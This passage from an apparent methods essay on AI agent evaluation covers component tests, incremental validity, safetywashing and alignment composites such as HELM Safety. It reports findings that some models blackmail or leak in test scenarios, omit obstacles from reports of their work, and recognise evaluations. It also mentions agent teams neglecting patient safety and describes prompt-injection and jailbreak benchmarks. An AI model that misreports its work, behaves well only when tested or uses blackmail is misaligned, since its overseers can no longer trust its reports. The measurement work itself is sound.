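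The six models ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in the medical and financial tasks. The correlation between their ranking in the drone task and the ranking in either of the other tasks was only 0.33 on Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of models keep their order with how many reverse it. Grok 4 accounted for the whole difference because it was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The other five models ranked in the same order in all three tasks.

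For five models, this is good evidence that a propensity can carry over between domains with little in common. But Sun and colleagues identified Grok 4 as the exception after seeing all three sets of results. An evaluator who has tested a seventh model on one task doesn't know whether it will behave like the five or like Grok 4. One exception among six models is compatible with a true exception rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

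Grok 4's inconsistent decisions were some warning that its propensity score might be unreliable. At similar levels of stated risk, it chose its usual decision in only 66% of medical trials and 78% of drone trials, the lowest rate on each task. An evaluator might therefore trust propensity scores only from models that decide consistently. Repeating the risk ratings would have been a worse check, because Qwen3-Max rated the same drone conditions very differently but kept its rank among the models.

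The result also depended on the measure. When models were ranked by the steepness of the curve, which shows how strongly a model reacts to rising risk, their order changed across tasks. Even a perfectly stable ranking would show only which of two models will take more risk, not whether that model is safe enough to invest a pension.

### From one agent to a team

Some scenarios differ only in the number of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave two software tasks first to one agent and then to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the other was to build a news recommender. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal that no program could meet together, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured. The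 table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Team losses on the sepsis task range from 1 point to 59, so an evaluator can't predict a team's score by subtracting a fixed amount from the single-agent score. The order of the models also changes between tasks, with Mythos Preview having the largest loss on one and the smallest on the other. The two columns use different measures of safety, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared between them. Five models from one developer are too few to estimate how well single-agent scores predict team scores in general, but they show that a small loss on one task doesn't guarantee a small loss on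 another.

Much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams came from diffusion of responsibility, where each agent kept to its own part and left the safety of the whole to others. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether anyone in a run tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, the gap fell from 24 points to 4 after they adjusted for these three behaviours. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. Like the behavioural measurements in COMPACT, these come from the runs they explain, so they can't be used to predict performance in advance. They do suggest a missing component, which is whether an agent checks the whole result when its instructions cover only a part.

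How a team is organised also affects how useful a single-agent test is. When the manager wrote a safety specification and made one programmer responsible for whole-system safety, sepsis teams returned to the range of single agents. Recommender teams came within a few points of single agents, except for Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points below. A single agent's score was therefore a fair guide to a team's score only when the team had a clear line of responsibility. Evaluators should record who is responsible for what in the target scenario, along with its payoffs.

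### What happens with people

Kumar and colleagues' games come from experiments with people, and have been disappointing predictors of how people behave outside the laboratory. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had participants play several standard games about sharing and trust, then observed how they responded to real requests, such as for a donation or help, and asked them about similar behaviour in the past. The games explained little of the participants' responses or their reported past behaviour. A single request is an unreliable sample of a person's conduct, as with Hartshorne and May's honesty tests, but an evaluator may have to predict a single negotiation, which is also an unreliable sample.

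Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had much more success in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. They asked people to lead groups of AI agents in solving problems. They also randomly assigned the same people to lead several human groups, which let them estimate how much each leader improved a group's results. The leadership measures from the AI and human groups correlated at 0.81.

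The most likely reason for the contrast is that one test resembled its target more closely than the other. A game about dividing money has little in common with being asked for help, whereas Weidmann and colleagues kept the role of leader and mainly changed the teammates. The same explanation fits assessment centres, and it suggests that a short negotiation with simulated suppliers would test an agent better than an abstract game. But the leaders in the experiment were all human, so an evaluator can't infer from the 0.81 how well an AI agent's results with simulated partners would predict its results with real ones.

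## Showing that component tests add to a general capability score

A component test that resembles its target will often predict it, but the test is worth running only if it has incremental validity, meaning that it improves on predictions made from the general capability score alone. Published benchmarks provide that score for most models with almost no extra work.

### Calculating the gain

Suppose that the capability score correlates at 0.60 with results in the supplier negotiation. The commitment-keeping test correlates at 0.50 with the same results, and the two predictors correlate at 0.70 with each other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so capability alone explains 36.0% and the component alone 25.0%. Together they explain much less than 61%, because they overlap. The component's extra share is

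Gain = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between capability and the results, r₂ is the correlation between the component and the results, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. If the component predicted the results only through its correlation with capability, its correlation with them would be r₁ × r₁₂, or 0.42. The actual correlation is 0.08 higher, and 0.08² / 0.51 is 0.013. The component therefore adds 1.3 percentage points to the variance explained, bringing the total to 37.3%.

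If negotiation results have a standard deviation of 15 points, this gain reduces the typical prediction error from 12.0 points to 11.9, which would hardly justify running the test. The gain is small because the component overlaps with capability. A component with the same 0.50 correlation with the results, but a correlation of only 0.20 with capability, would add 15 percentage points of explained variance.

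The evaluator should also check the direction of the effect. If commitment-keeping correlated at only 0.30 with the results, the formula would give a larger gain, 2.8 points, because models that keep more commitments would do worse than equally capable models that keep fewer.

Such gains are very hard to detect with a small panel of models. With 20 models, a column of random numbers would appear to add about 3.5 points on average, and four such columns about 14. Measuring the gain on models left out of the fitting removes this bias, but an evaluator would still need roughly 400 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.3 points.

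### Safety tests that track capability

Much of the current concern about this overlap goes back to *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on the direction along which the models differed most across 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then computed the score's rank correlation with a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher means safer.

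| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
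| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability score captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks used to compute it, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.84 with each. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore track capability nearly as closely as the capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely track capability, and recommend reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

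*Safetywashing* examines whether a developer can raise a safety score just by building a more capable model. A negative correlation is reassuring on that question, and the paper describes the correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as low. For an evaluator who wants to know what a test adds to a capability score, the sign doesn't matter, because capability predicts sycophancy equally well whether the correlation is −0.67 or 0.67.

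The correlation with capability is also only one of the three numbers in the formula. A test that overlaps with capability as much as ETHICS does could still add 13 points if it correlated at 0.70 with the negotiation results. Similarly, Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor correlates at 0.72 with capability, but that doesn't show the factor is useless for prediction.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge overlap with capability more than tests of propensities do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring the overlap. If they are right, tests of predicting a partner's move will probably overlap with capability more than tests of keeping commitments. Propensities can diverge from capability, as when o3 finished far fewer shared tasks than the weaker o3-mini.

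Comparisons between models offer some further evidence that capability and safety scores diverge. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how 15 models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the benchmark's own capability score by 0.71 but lowered its safety score by 0.09. Two upgrades within the Gemini family raised capability by about 0.6 and safety by about 0.1 or less. Three comparisons can't establish a general pattern, but they make it doubtful that a capability score could replace a safety test of this kind.

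### A noisy capability score flatters the component

The calculation above assumes that the capability score measures capability perfectly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how misleading this assumption can be. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained. Over 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to contribute separately to predicting deaths 92% of the time.

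The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose negotiation results depend only on a model's true capability, with a correlation of 0.7. The capability score has a reliability of 0.7. The so-called commitment test measures nothing except capability, and does so less accurately, with a loading of 0.7. The correlations are then:

- capability score and results: 0.7 × √0.7 = 0.586
- commitment test and results: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.490
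- capability score and commitment test: √0.7 × 0.7 = 0.586

The capability score explains 34.3% of the variance in the results, and adding the commitment test raises this to 37.6%. The test appears to add 3.3 percentage points, more than twice the gain in the first example, even though it doesn't measure a separate skill.

Testing more models makes this mistake more likely. The spurious gain would be statistically significant about 15% of the time with 20 models and about 80% of the time with 155, because a larger sample measures the remaining association more precisely. That association still comes from capability. Studies that control for a few benchmark scores, as Kumar and colleagues did with their economic games, therefore remove only part of capability's influence.

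Averaging four capability scores, each as reliable as the one in the example, would raise the reliability to 0.90 and shrink the spurious gain to 0.4 points. The scores need to come from different benchmarks, not from repeated runs of one, because a knowledge test might give nearly identical scores on every run and still cover only part of the capability that matters in a negotiation.

Latent-variable models address the problem more directly by estimating the error in each score and then relating the underlying attributes to the outcome. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this approach with ordinary regression, using data from 604 people who had filled in two rival personality questionnaires. In the regressions, the two questionnaires' extraversion scores each helped separately to predict many everyday behaviours, as if they measured different traits. These separate contributions almost never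 appeared in the latent-variable models.

The less reliable the control variable, the larger the sample needed to detect a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after adjusting both variables for the control. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with a strong confounder, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 took about 80 subjects when the control variable was perfectly reliable, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when it was 0.4. Few studies of language models have even 80 independent models.

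With a small panel, the evaluator can follow their simpler suggestion of assuming a range of reliabilities and seeing where the conclusion changes. In the first example, the gain from commitment-keeping falls to zero if the capability score has a reliability of 0.84 (0.42 divided by 0.50). At any lower reliability, commitment-keeping would seem to make results worse. The evaluator shouldn't call it a separate contributor to good results without some reason to think the capability score's reliability is above 0.84.

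Held-out prediction guards against gains that come from chance, but it would not remove the 3.3-point gain, because a second noisy measure of capability does improve the forecast. An evaluator who only wants a forecast can use the commitment test for that gain. But a second capability benchmark as good as the first would add 6.1 points, so it makes sense to try one first.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

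*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agent-safety scores add information to a general capability score, using four benchmarks and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. The other three benchmarks test the model as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo check whether it obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm checks whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to analyse.

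They first found a fault in R-Judge's official score. This score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored below this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini both had F1 scores of about 0.70, although Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe and o3-mini recognised 97%.

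R-Judge's overlap with capability also depends on the score used. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast between two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers, while the other had a correlation of 0.20. Evaluators therefore need to check the overlap for the exact score they use.

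Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off in a small panel of models that disappeared in a larger one. Across their first seven models, R-Judge specificity (recognising harmless behaviour) and AgentHarm safety (refusing harmful tasks) had a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models it was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the share expected from two unrelated rankings.

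The test of incremental validity used an average of MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the capability score. It compared the safety scores with three outcomes: success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. The first row below gives the capability score's rank correlation with each outcome. The other rows give partial correlations, adjusted for capability.

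| Score | Retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

None of the safety scores added detectably to capability in predicting success on the retail tasks, but the study was too small to show that they add nothing. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if the correlation was about 0.62 or larger. A correlation of 0.62 would raise the explained variance from 36% to about 61%. A correlation of 0.4 would raise it to 46%, a gain most evaluators would welcome, but the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting one that size. The 95% interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so a strong negative relationship remains possible.

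There was also little reason to expect a positive result, since refusing harmful tasks has no obvious bearing on retail work. Wang and colleagues included the retail tasks to check that the safety scores weren't just measuring capability. A true correlation of zero would therefore count in the benchmarks' favor, but the study can't show that the correlation is zero either.

AgentHarm's result for jailbreaks is much stronger. The 95% interval for its partial correlation, from resampling whole developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Noise in the capability score is unlikely to explain this result, because capability hardly correlates with resistance to jailbreaks. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the score with models' refusal rate, the partial correlation fell only to 0.67.

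Two models had no valid AgentHarm score. If they are given the least favourable values, the correlation falls to 0.46 and its interval includes zero. The two tests are also similar, since both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The result is good evidence that this tendency extends from tasks with tools to plain text requests. It doesn't show that AgentHarm predicts safety more broadly, and AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

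More capable models did better on the retail tasks but blackmailed or leaked more often. The correlation for blackmail and leaking weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, though the change was within the margin of error. A capability score may therefore be a harder baseline to beat for some outcomes than for others.

### Do propensities improve on capabilities?

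Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found only a small improvement from combining propensities with capabilities. They gave ten models 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half the questions could be answered from the passage, and the right response to the other half was to say that they couldn't be answered. The relevant propensity is the readiness to answer without knowing. Some prompts pushed each model towards too much caution, some towards too much confidence, and some towards neither.

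A language model rated every question on 18 capabilities the question might require, and on the range of each propensity that would suit the question. For each model and prompt, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right, first from the capability ratings alone and then with the propensity ratings added. The table gives the average AUC on questions not used in training.

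| Prompt | Capabilities only | With readiness to answer | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The gain from the one relevant propensity was between 0.016 and 0.019, or about two more correctly ordered pairs of questions in every 100. It was about as large with the neutral prompt as with the others, so it doesn't depend entirely on pushing the models to extremes.

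Still, the cautious and overconfident prompts were meant to produce levels of −2 and +2, while the models' measured readiness to answer without any prompt ranged only from −0.71 to 0.64. Romero and colleagues suggest using the same kind of prompting with their battery, but an evaluator who wants to compare models' cooperativeness would also need to measure them unprompted.

A second experiment used six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions and logic puzzles, none designed around a propensity. When the classifier had trained on questions from all six, adding propensities raised the AUC by a negligible 0.0015. When one benchmark was left out of training, the gain on it was 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the 12 models (p = 0.007). Perhaps the classifier can recognise familiar kinds of question from the capability ratings alone, so propensities help only with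 unfamiliar ones. The p-value treats the 12 models as independent, but all of them were tested on the same six benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that the gain would hold on a seventh.

These classifiers predict which questions a given model will get right, not which of two models will do better, and they need the model's answers to many other questions first. A propensity could improve these predictions without helping to rank 20 models in the supplier negotiation.

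### Choosing the baseline before seeing the results

The size of any gain depends on the baseline. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid professional work, and predicted each of those four from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in held-out results. Three factors extracted from the same scores explained 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

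Zhu's method description gives the first factor as the single-index baseline, but the published gain is measured against the plain average. The first factor explained only 11% of the variance. The reduction in error would have been about 0.7 against that factor, nearly 20 times the published reduction. The average was the better choice, because beating a weak baseline is no reason to prefer the more complicated predictor.

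Zhu also fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before capturing the data. One was that adjusting for release date would reduce the first factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The reduction was 14.9, and the paper reports the hypothesis as not met. However, the plan didn't specify the type of prediction rule, and this choice can reverse the result. Three factors predicted better than the average did with linear rules, but worse with rules based on decision trees. Relying on the linear rules was reasonable because they fitted better, but the plan should have specified them. Wang and colleagues also wrote plans, but they had no independent record of when they wrote them, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore call all their analyses exploratory.

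A good baseline includes the best predictors that an evaluator can get with little effort, such as an average of several capability benchmarks and the model's release date. Zhu found that release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the four professional benchmarks. The developer's identity may matter even more for propensities. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 19%.

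A panel of 20 models is too small to estimate a separate effect for every developer, but the evaluator can compare pairs of models from the same developer. Five developers with four models each give 30 such pairs. If the model with the higher commitment-keeping score is the better negotiator in only about half of them, most of the test's apparent predictive value probably comes from differences between developers.

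The plan should also state the smallest gain that would make the component tests worth running. For example, the evaluator might decide that they must reduce the typical error on held-out negotiation results from 12 points to 11, which requires explained variance to rise by about 10 percentage points. With a panel of 20 models, the evaluator would miss a true gain of that size more often than detect it. The plan should therefore allow for an inconclusive result, where the interval for the gain includes both zero and the required gain, and state whether the evaluator will then add more model families or test the models on the negotiation directly.

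## Combining component scores into one alignment score

The evaluator in the invented example has four component scores for each of 20 models. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers will probably pick only one model, so someone will eventually add up the four scores. Many benchmarks already include such a total, labeled "safety" or "alignment". Whether the total is useful depends on what it represents and what decision people use it to make.

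### Two kinds of composite

A reflective composite estimates a single trait that causes all the scores. The readings of four thermometers in the same room rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all, and averaging them cancels some of their errors. Removing one thermometer makes the average a little noisier but doesn't change what it measures.

A formative composite is an index defined by its components. Sociologists, for example, combine income, education and occupation into an index of social status. A pay rise increases a person's score on this index, but no underlying status caused the pay rise. If the sociologists drop education, they have a different index.

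A composite of the four cooperation scores is reflective if the evaluator believes that models have a general cooperativeness which shows up in all four tests, and formative if the evaluator has simply decided that the four things tested make a good negotiating agent.

A reflective composite needs evidence that one factor can reproduce the correlations between the tests in every framing. The score should also correlate with new tests of the same trait. For a formative composite, correlations between the components don't count for or against it. The evaluator has to justify the choice of components and their weights, for instance by explaining how much promise-keeping a buyer should give up for better predictions of a partner's moves. If the composite is also meant to forecast results, the evaluator has to check the forecasts.

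A test developer who wants to measure one trait will usually remove any test that hardly correlates with the others. Doing the same to a formative index can damage it, because the removed test may be the one that adds the most information.

### How well a total predicts

Suppose the evaluator rescales k tests to have the same standard deviation and adds them with equal weights. The correlation between the total and the outcome, which psychologists call its validity, is

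validity = k × v / √(k + k(k − 1) × r)

Here v is the average correlation between a test and the outcome, and r is the average correlation between two tests. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total. Each test contributes 1 to the variance, and each pair of tests contributes 2r.

The table applies the formula to four tests that each correlate at 0.30 with negotiation results. The third column gives the total's reliability, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, and the last column gives the highest validity the total could reach if the evaluator kept adding similar tests.

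| Correlation between tests | Validity of the total | Reliability of the total | Highest possible validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.39 |

The total of the four tests in the first row predicts best, even though those tests look like a poor measure of any single trait. The tests in the last row look like an excellent measure of one trait, but they mostly repeat one another, so adding 100 more would hardly improve the prediction. High internal consistency is therefore no evidence that a composite predicts anything. The 0.95 is a theoretical limit, since an evaluator would soon run out of relevant tests that are nearly unrelated to one another.

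The formula assumes that a higher score is better on every test. Suppose the four tests correlate at 0.30 with each other and the evaluator scores one of them in the wrong direction. That test's correlation with the outcome changes from 0.30 to −0.30, so the top of the fraction falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Three of the six correlations between tests also change sign and cancel the other three, so the combined score has a standard deviation of 2. Its validity falls from 0.44 to 0.30, the same as a single test's. Leaving out the reversed test would have given 0.41.

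This mistake is easy to make with propensities such as assertiveness, which had no single right direction across Shoresh and colleagues' games.

### Reversing a refusal benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined real safety benchmarks that score models in opposite directions. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure refusal, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests, so its scores tend to fall as the other two rise. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but the average of all three pairwise correlations is −0.18.

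They then measured how well a short test could recover the models' order on this composite. For each model left out of the fitting, a program picked 25 items one at a time, each the most informative given the model's answers so far. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is how sharply the item separates models and P is the chance that this model passes it. If a is 1, an item that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives 0.25, and one that it has a 95% chance of passing gives just under 0.05, so the first gives about as much information as five of the second. The order from the short test had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the order on the full composite.

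When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the direction of the OR-Bench-Hard score and changed nothing else, the average correlation between the three benchmarks rose to 0.78 and the recovery to 0.96. With the same reversal in the composite of all eight benchmarks, 25 randomly chosen items recovered the order at 0.82 instead of 0.65. That was a bigger improvement than any of their methods for choosing items produced.

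The reversal fixes a statistical problem if the composite measures how readily a model refuses, but it is a poor choice if the composite measures how well a model behaves. Three hypothetical models show why.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
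| Refuses only harmful requests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The reversed average ranks the model that refuses everything above the one that makes no mistakes. The plain average ranks the best model first, although this average is harder to estimate from a short test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe composites with conflicting directions as incoherent, which is fair if the aim is to estimate one trait. But the plain average is coherent as a formative index. It rewards two kinds of behaviour that people want and that are hard to combine in today's models.

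No statistical rule can decide whether a higher score on a test should count as better or worse, because the evaluator may value two things that conflict. Among the eight benchmarks, truthfulness on TruthfulQA correlates at −0.56 with AHB, a test of refusing harmful requests. An evaluator who reversed every score that correlated negatively with refusal would deduct marks for true answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't do this, and they accept that any combined score depends on a choice about what each outcome is worth.

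The plain average still gives refusal too much weight, since it counts refusal twice and helpfulness once. A model that became 10 percentage points more likely to refuse any given request would gain 10 points on two benchmarks and lose 10 on the third, raising its average by 3.3 points. In the full set of eight, five benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal, so the same change would raise the average by 5 points if the other two scores stayed the same.

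One remedy is to average HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, then average the result with OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would then both score 0.50, so indiscriminate refusal would no longer give a model an advantage. Equal weighting is still a judgement. The operator of a chatbot for children might accept ten needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer, while a crime novelist probably would not.

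### What HELM Safety's average measures

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a public leaderboard from Stanford that reports one average for each model. The first version took the plain mean of scores on five benchmarks chosen to cover six kinds of risk, from violence to deception, which makes the average a formative index. The five are HarmBench, BBQ, SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly harmful prompts), AnthropicRedTeam (prompts from people trying to provoke harmful replies) and XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones).

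The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, collected these scores from a later version.

| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
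| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The five benchmarks have equal weight, but HarmBench largely determines how the models' averages differ. Its scores range over 0.58, while no other benchmark's scores range over more than 0.08. HarmBench accounts for about 80% of the 0.14 gap between the averages of GPT-5 and Grok-4. Ranking the models by HarmBench alone gives the same order as ranking them by the average, except for two models whose averages are nearly tied. The average is still a useful summary, but it contains much less than five benchmarks' worth of information about how the models differ.

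The label on that one influential component is also misleading. Kaiyom and colleagues say they selected HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work. But according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page on a later release with 81 models, the leaderboard gives models each harmful request directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps requests in 16 kinds of attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models both ways, an automated attack lowered the scores by 26% on average and changed the order of the models. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on direct requests (0.90 against 0.85) but much lower under attack (0.60 against 0.77). A composite using the attacked version could therefore have ranked some models differently under the same name. The Stanford AIMS page now lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning too many models score near the top for it to separate them well.

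A second composite, AIR-Bench, ranks the models in the same order as HELM Safety but gives them very different scores. It groups risks by categories from company policies and regulations. In the scores the Future of Life Institute (2025) also collected for this benchmark, GPT-5 averaged 0.93, Claude 0.90, Gemini 0.74, Llama 0.71, R1 0.48 and Grok-4 0.40. An evaluator with a pass mark of 0.80 would pass all six models on HELM Safety but only two on AIR-Bench. The matching rankings are therefore not evidence that either average shows which models are safe enough.

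AIR-Bench also shows that models with similar averages can have different strengths. GPT-5 leads Claude by 0.03 overall. It leads by 0.17 on system and operational risks but trails by 0.05 on content safety, which a company running a discussion forum might care about more.

Kaiyom and colleagues warn that their average can't show that a model is safe, and that even the best-scoring models are very likely to behave unsafely at times. This is a sensible reading, but it isn't obvious from a leaderboard.

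### An alignment average that would not have moved

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

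Suppose OpenAI had published only an average of 11 tests, each scored from 0 to 100. In this invented example, a new model scores 6 points higher than the old one on the workplace test, 3 points lower on each of the two tests for reporting obstacles, and the same on the other eight. The average would not change. A company that reads every line of an agent's work might be glad of the new model, but one that relies on the agent's own reports of what it finished would be worse off.

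The separate results also helped OpenAI find a remedy. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If it had seen only an unchanged average, it would have had no reason to write those instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had also kept separate sections for obeying restrictions, deceiving users and misbehaving in realistic workplaces.

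*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. This result doesn't belong in an average, because it affects how far a reader can trust the other scores. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its alignment scores could stay level while its ordinary conduct gets worse. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading while the challenges grow. That may be right, but level scores alone can't establish it.

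### Weights for harms that differ in frequency and severity

A composite score can only include risks that someone has tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with fixed prompts. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. An average of many such benchmarks may look comprehensive even if they all test the same familiar risks.

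The scores usually don't reflect how severe a failure is. In a plain pass rate, which is the share of cases that a model passes, a rude joke and working instructions for a poison can each count as one failure. In the review, 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues propose weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

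calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates and a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below is recalculated from the paper's other two columns. The published results for violence and sexual content don't match the paper's inputs, probably because two numbers were swapped.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
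|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The four refusal rates differ by less than 0.2, but the estimated number of answered requests differs by a factor of about 800. The plain average of the rates is 0.90, and the average weighted by frequency is 0.85. The weighted average better estimates how often the model refuses when ordinary users make such requests.

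A composite weighted by frequency would be a bad measure of danger, however. It would count sexual content more than 100 times as much as self-harm, although one answer about self-harm may do far more damage. Yu and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to combine likelihood with severity. Attackers also choose their requests, so a rare kind of request may become common once people discover that a model answers it. Evaluators who publish a composite should state which users and which harms its weights assume.

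### When one number is worth having

Composites are still useful despite these problems. A buyer who chooses one model over another has ranked them, even if nobody wrote down the weights, and other people can at least criticise a published formula. Sometimes the weights hardly matter. GPT-5 scores at least as high as Grok-4 on all five HELM Safety benchmarks, so no set of weights could put Grok-4 ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats GPT-5 only on BBQ. If the other four benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, Claude comes out ahead only if BBQ gets more than half of the total weight. Evaluators could easily publish this calculation next to a ranking.

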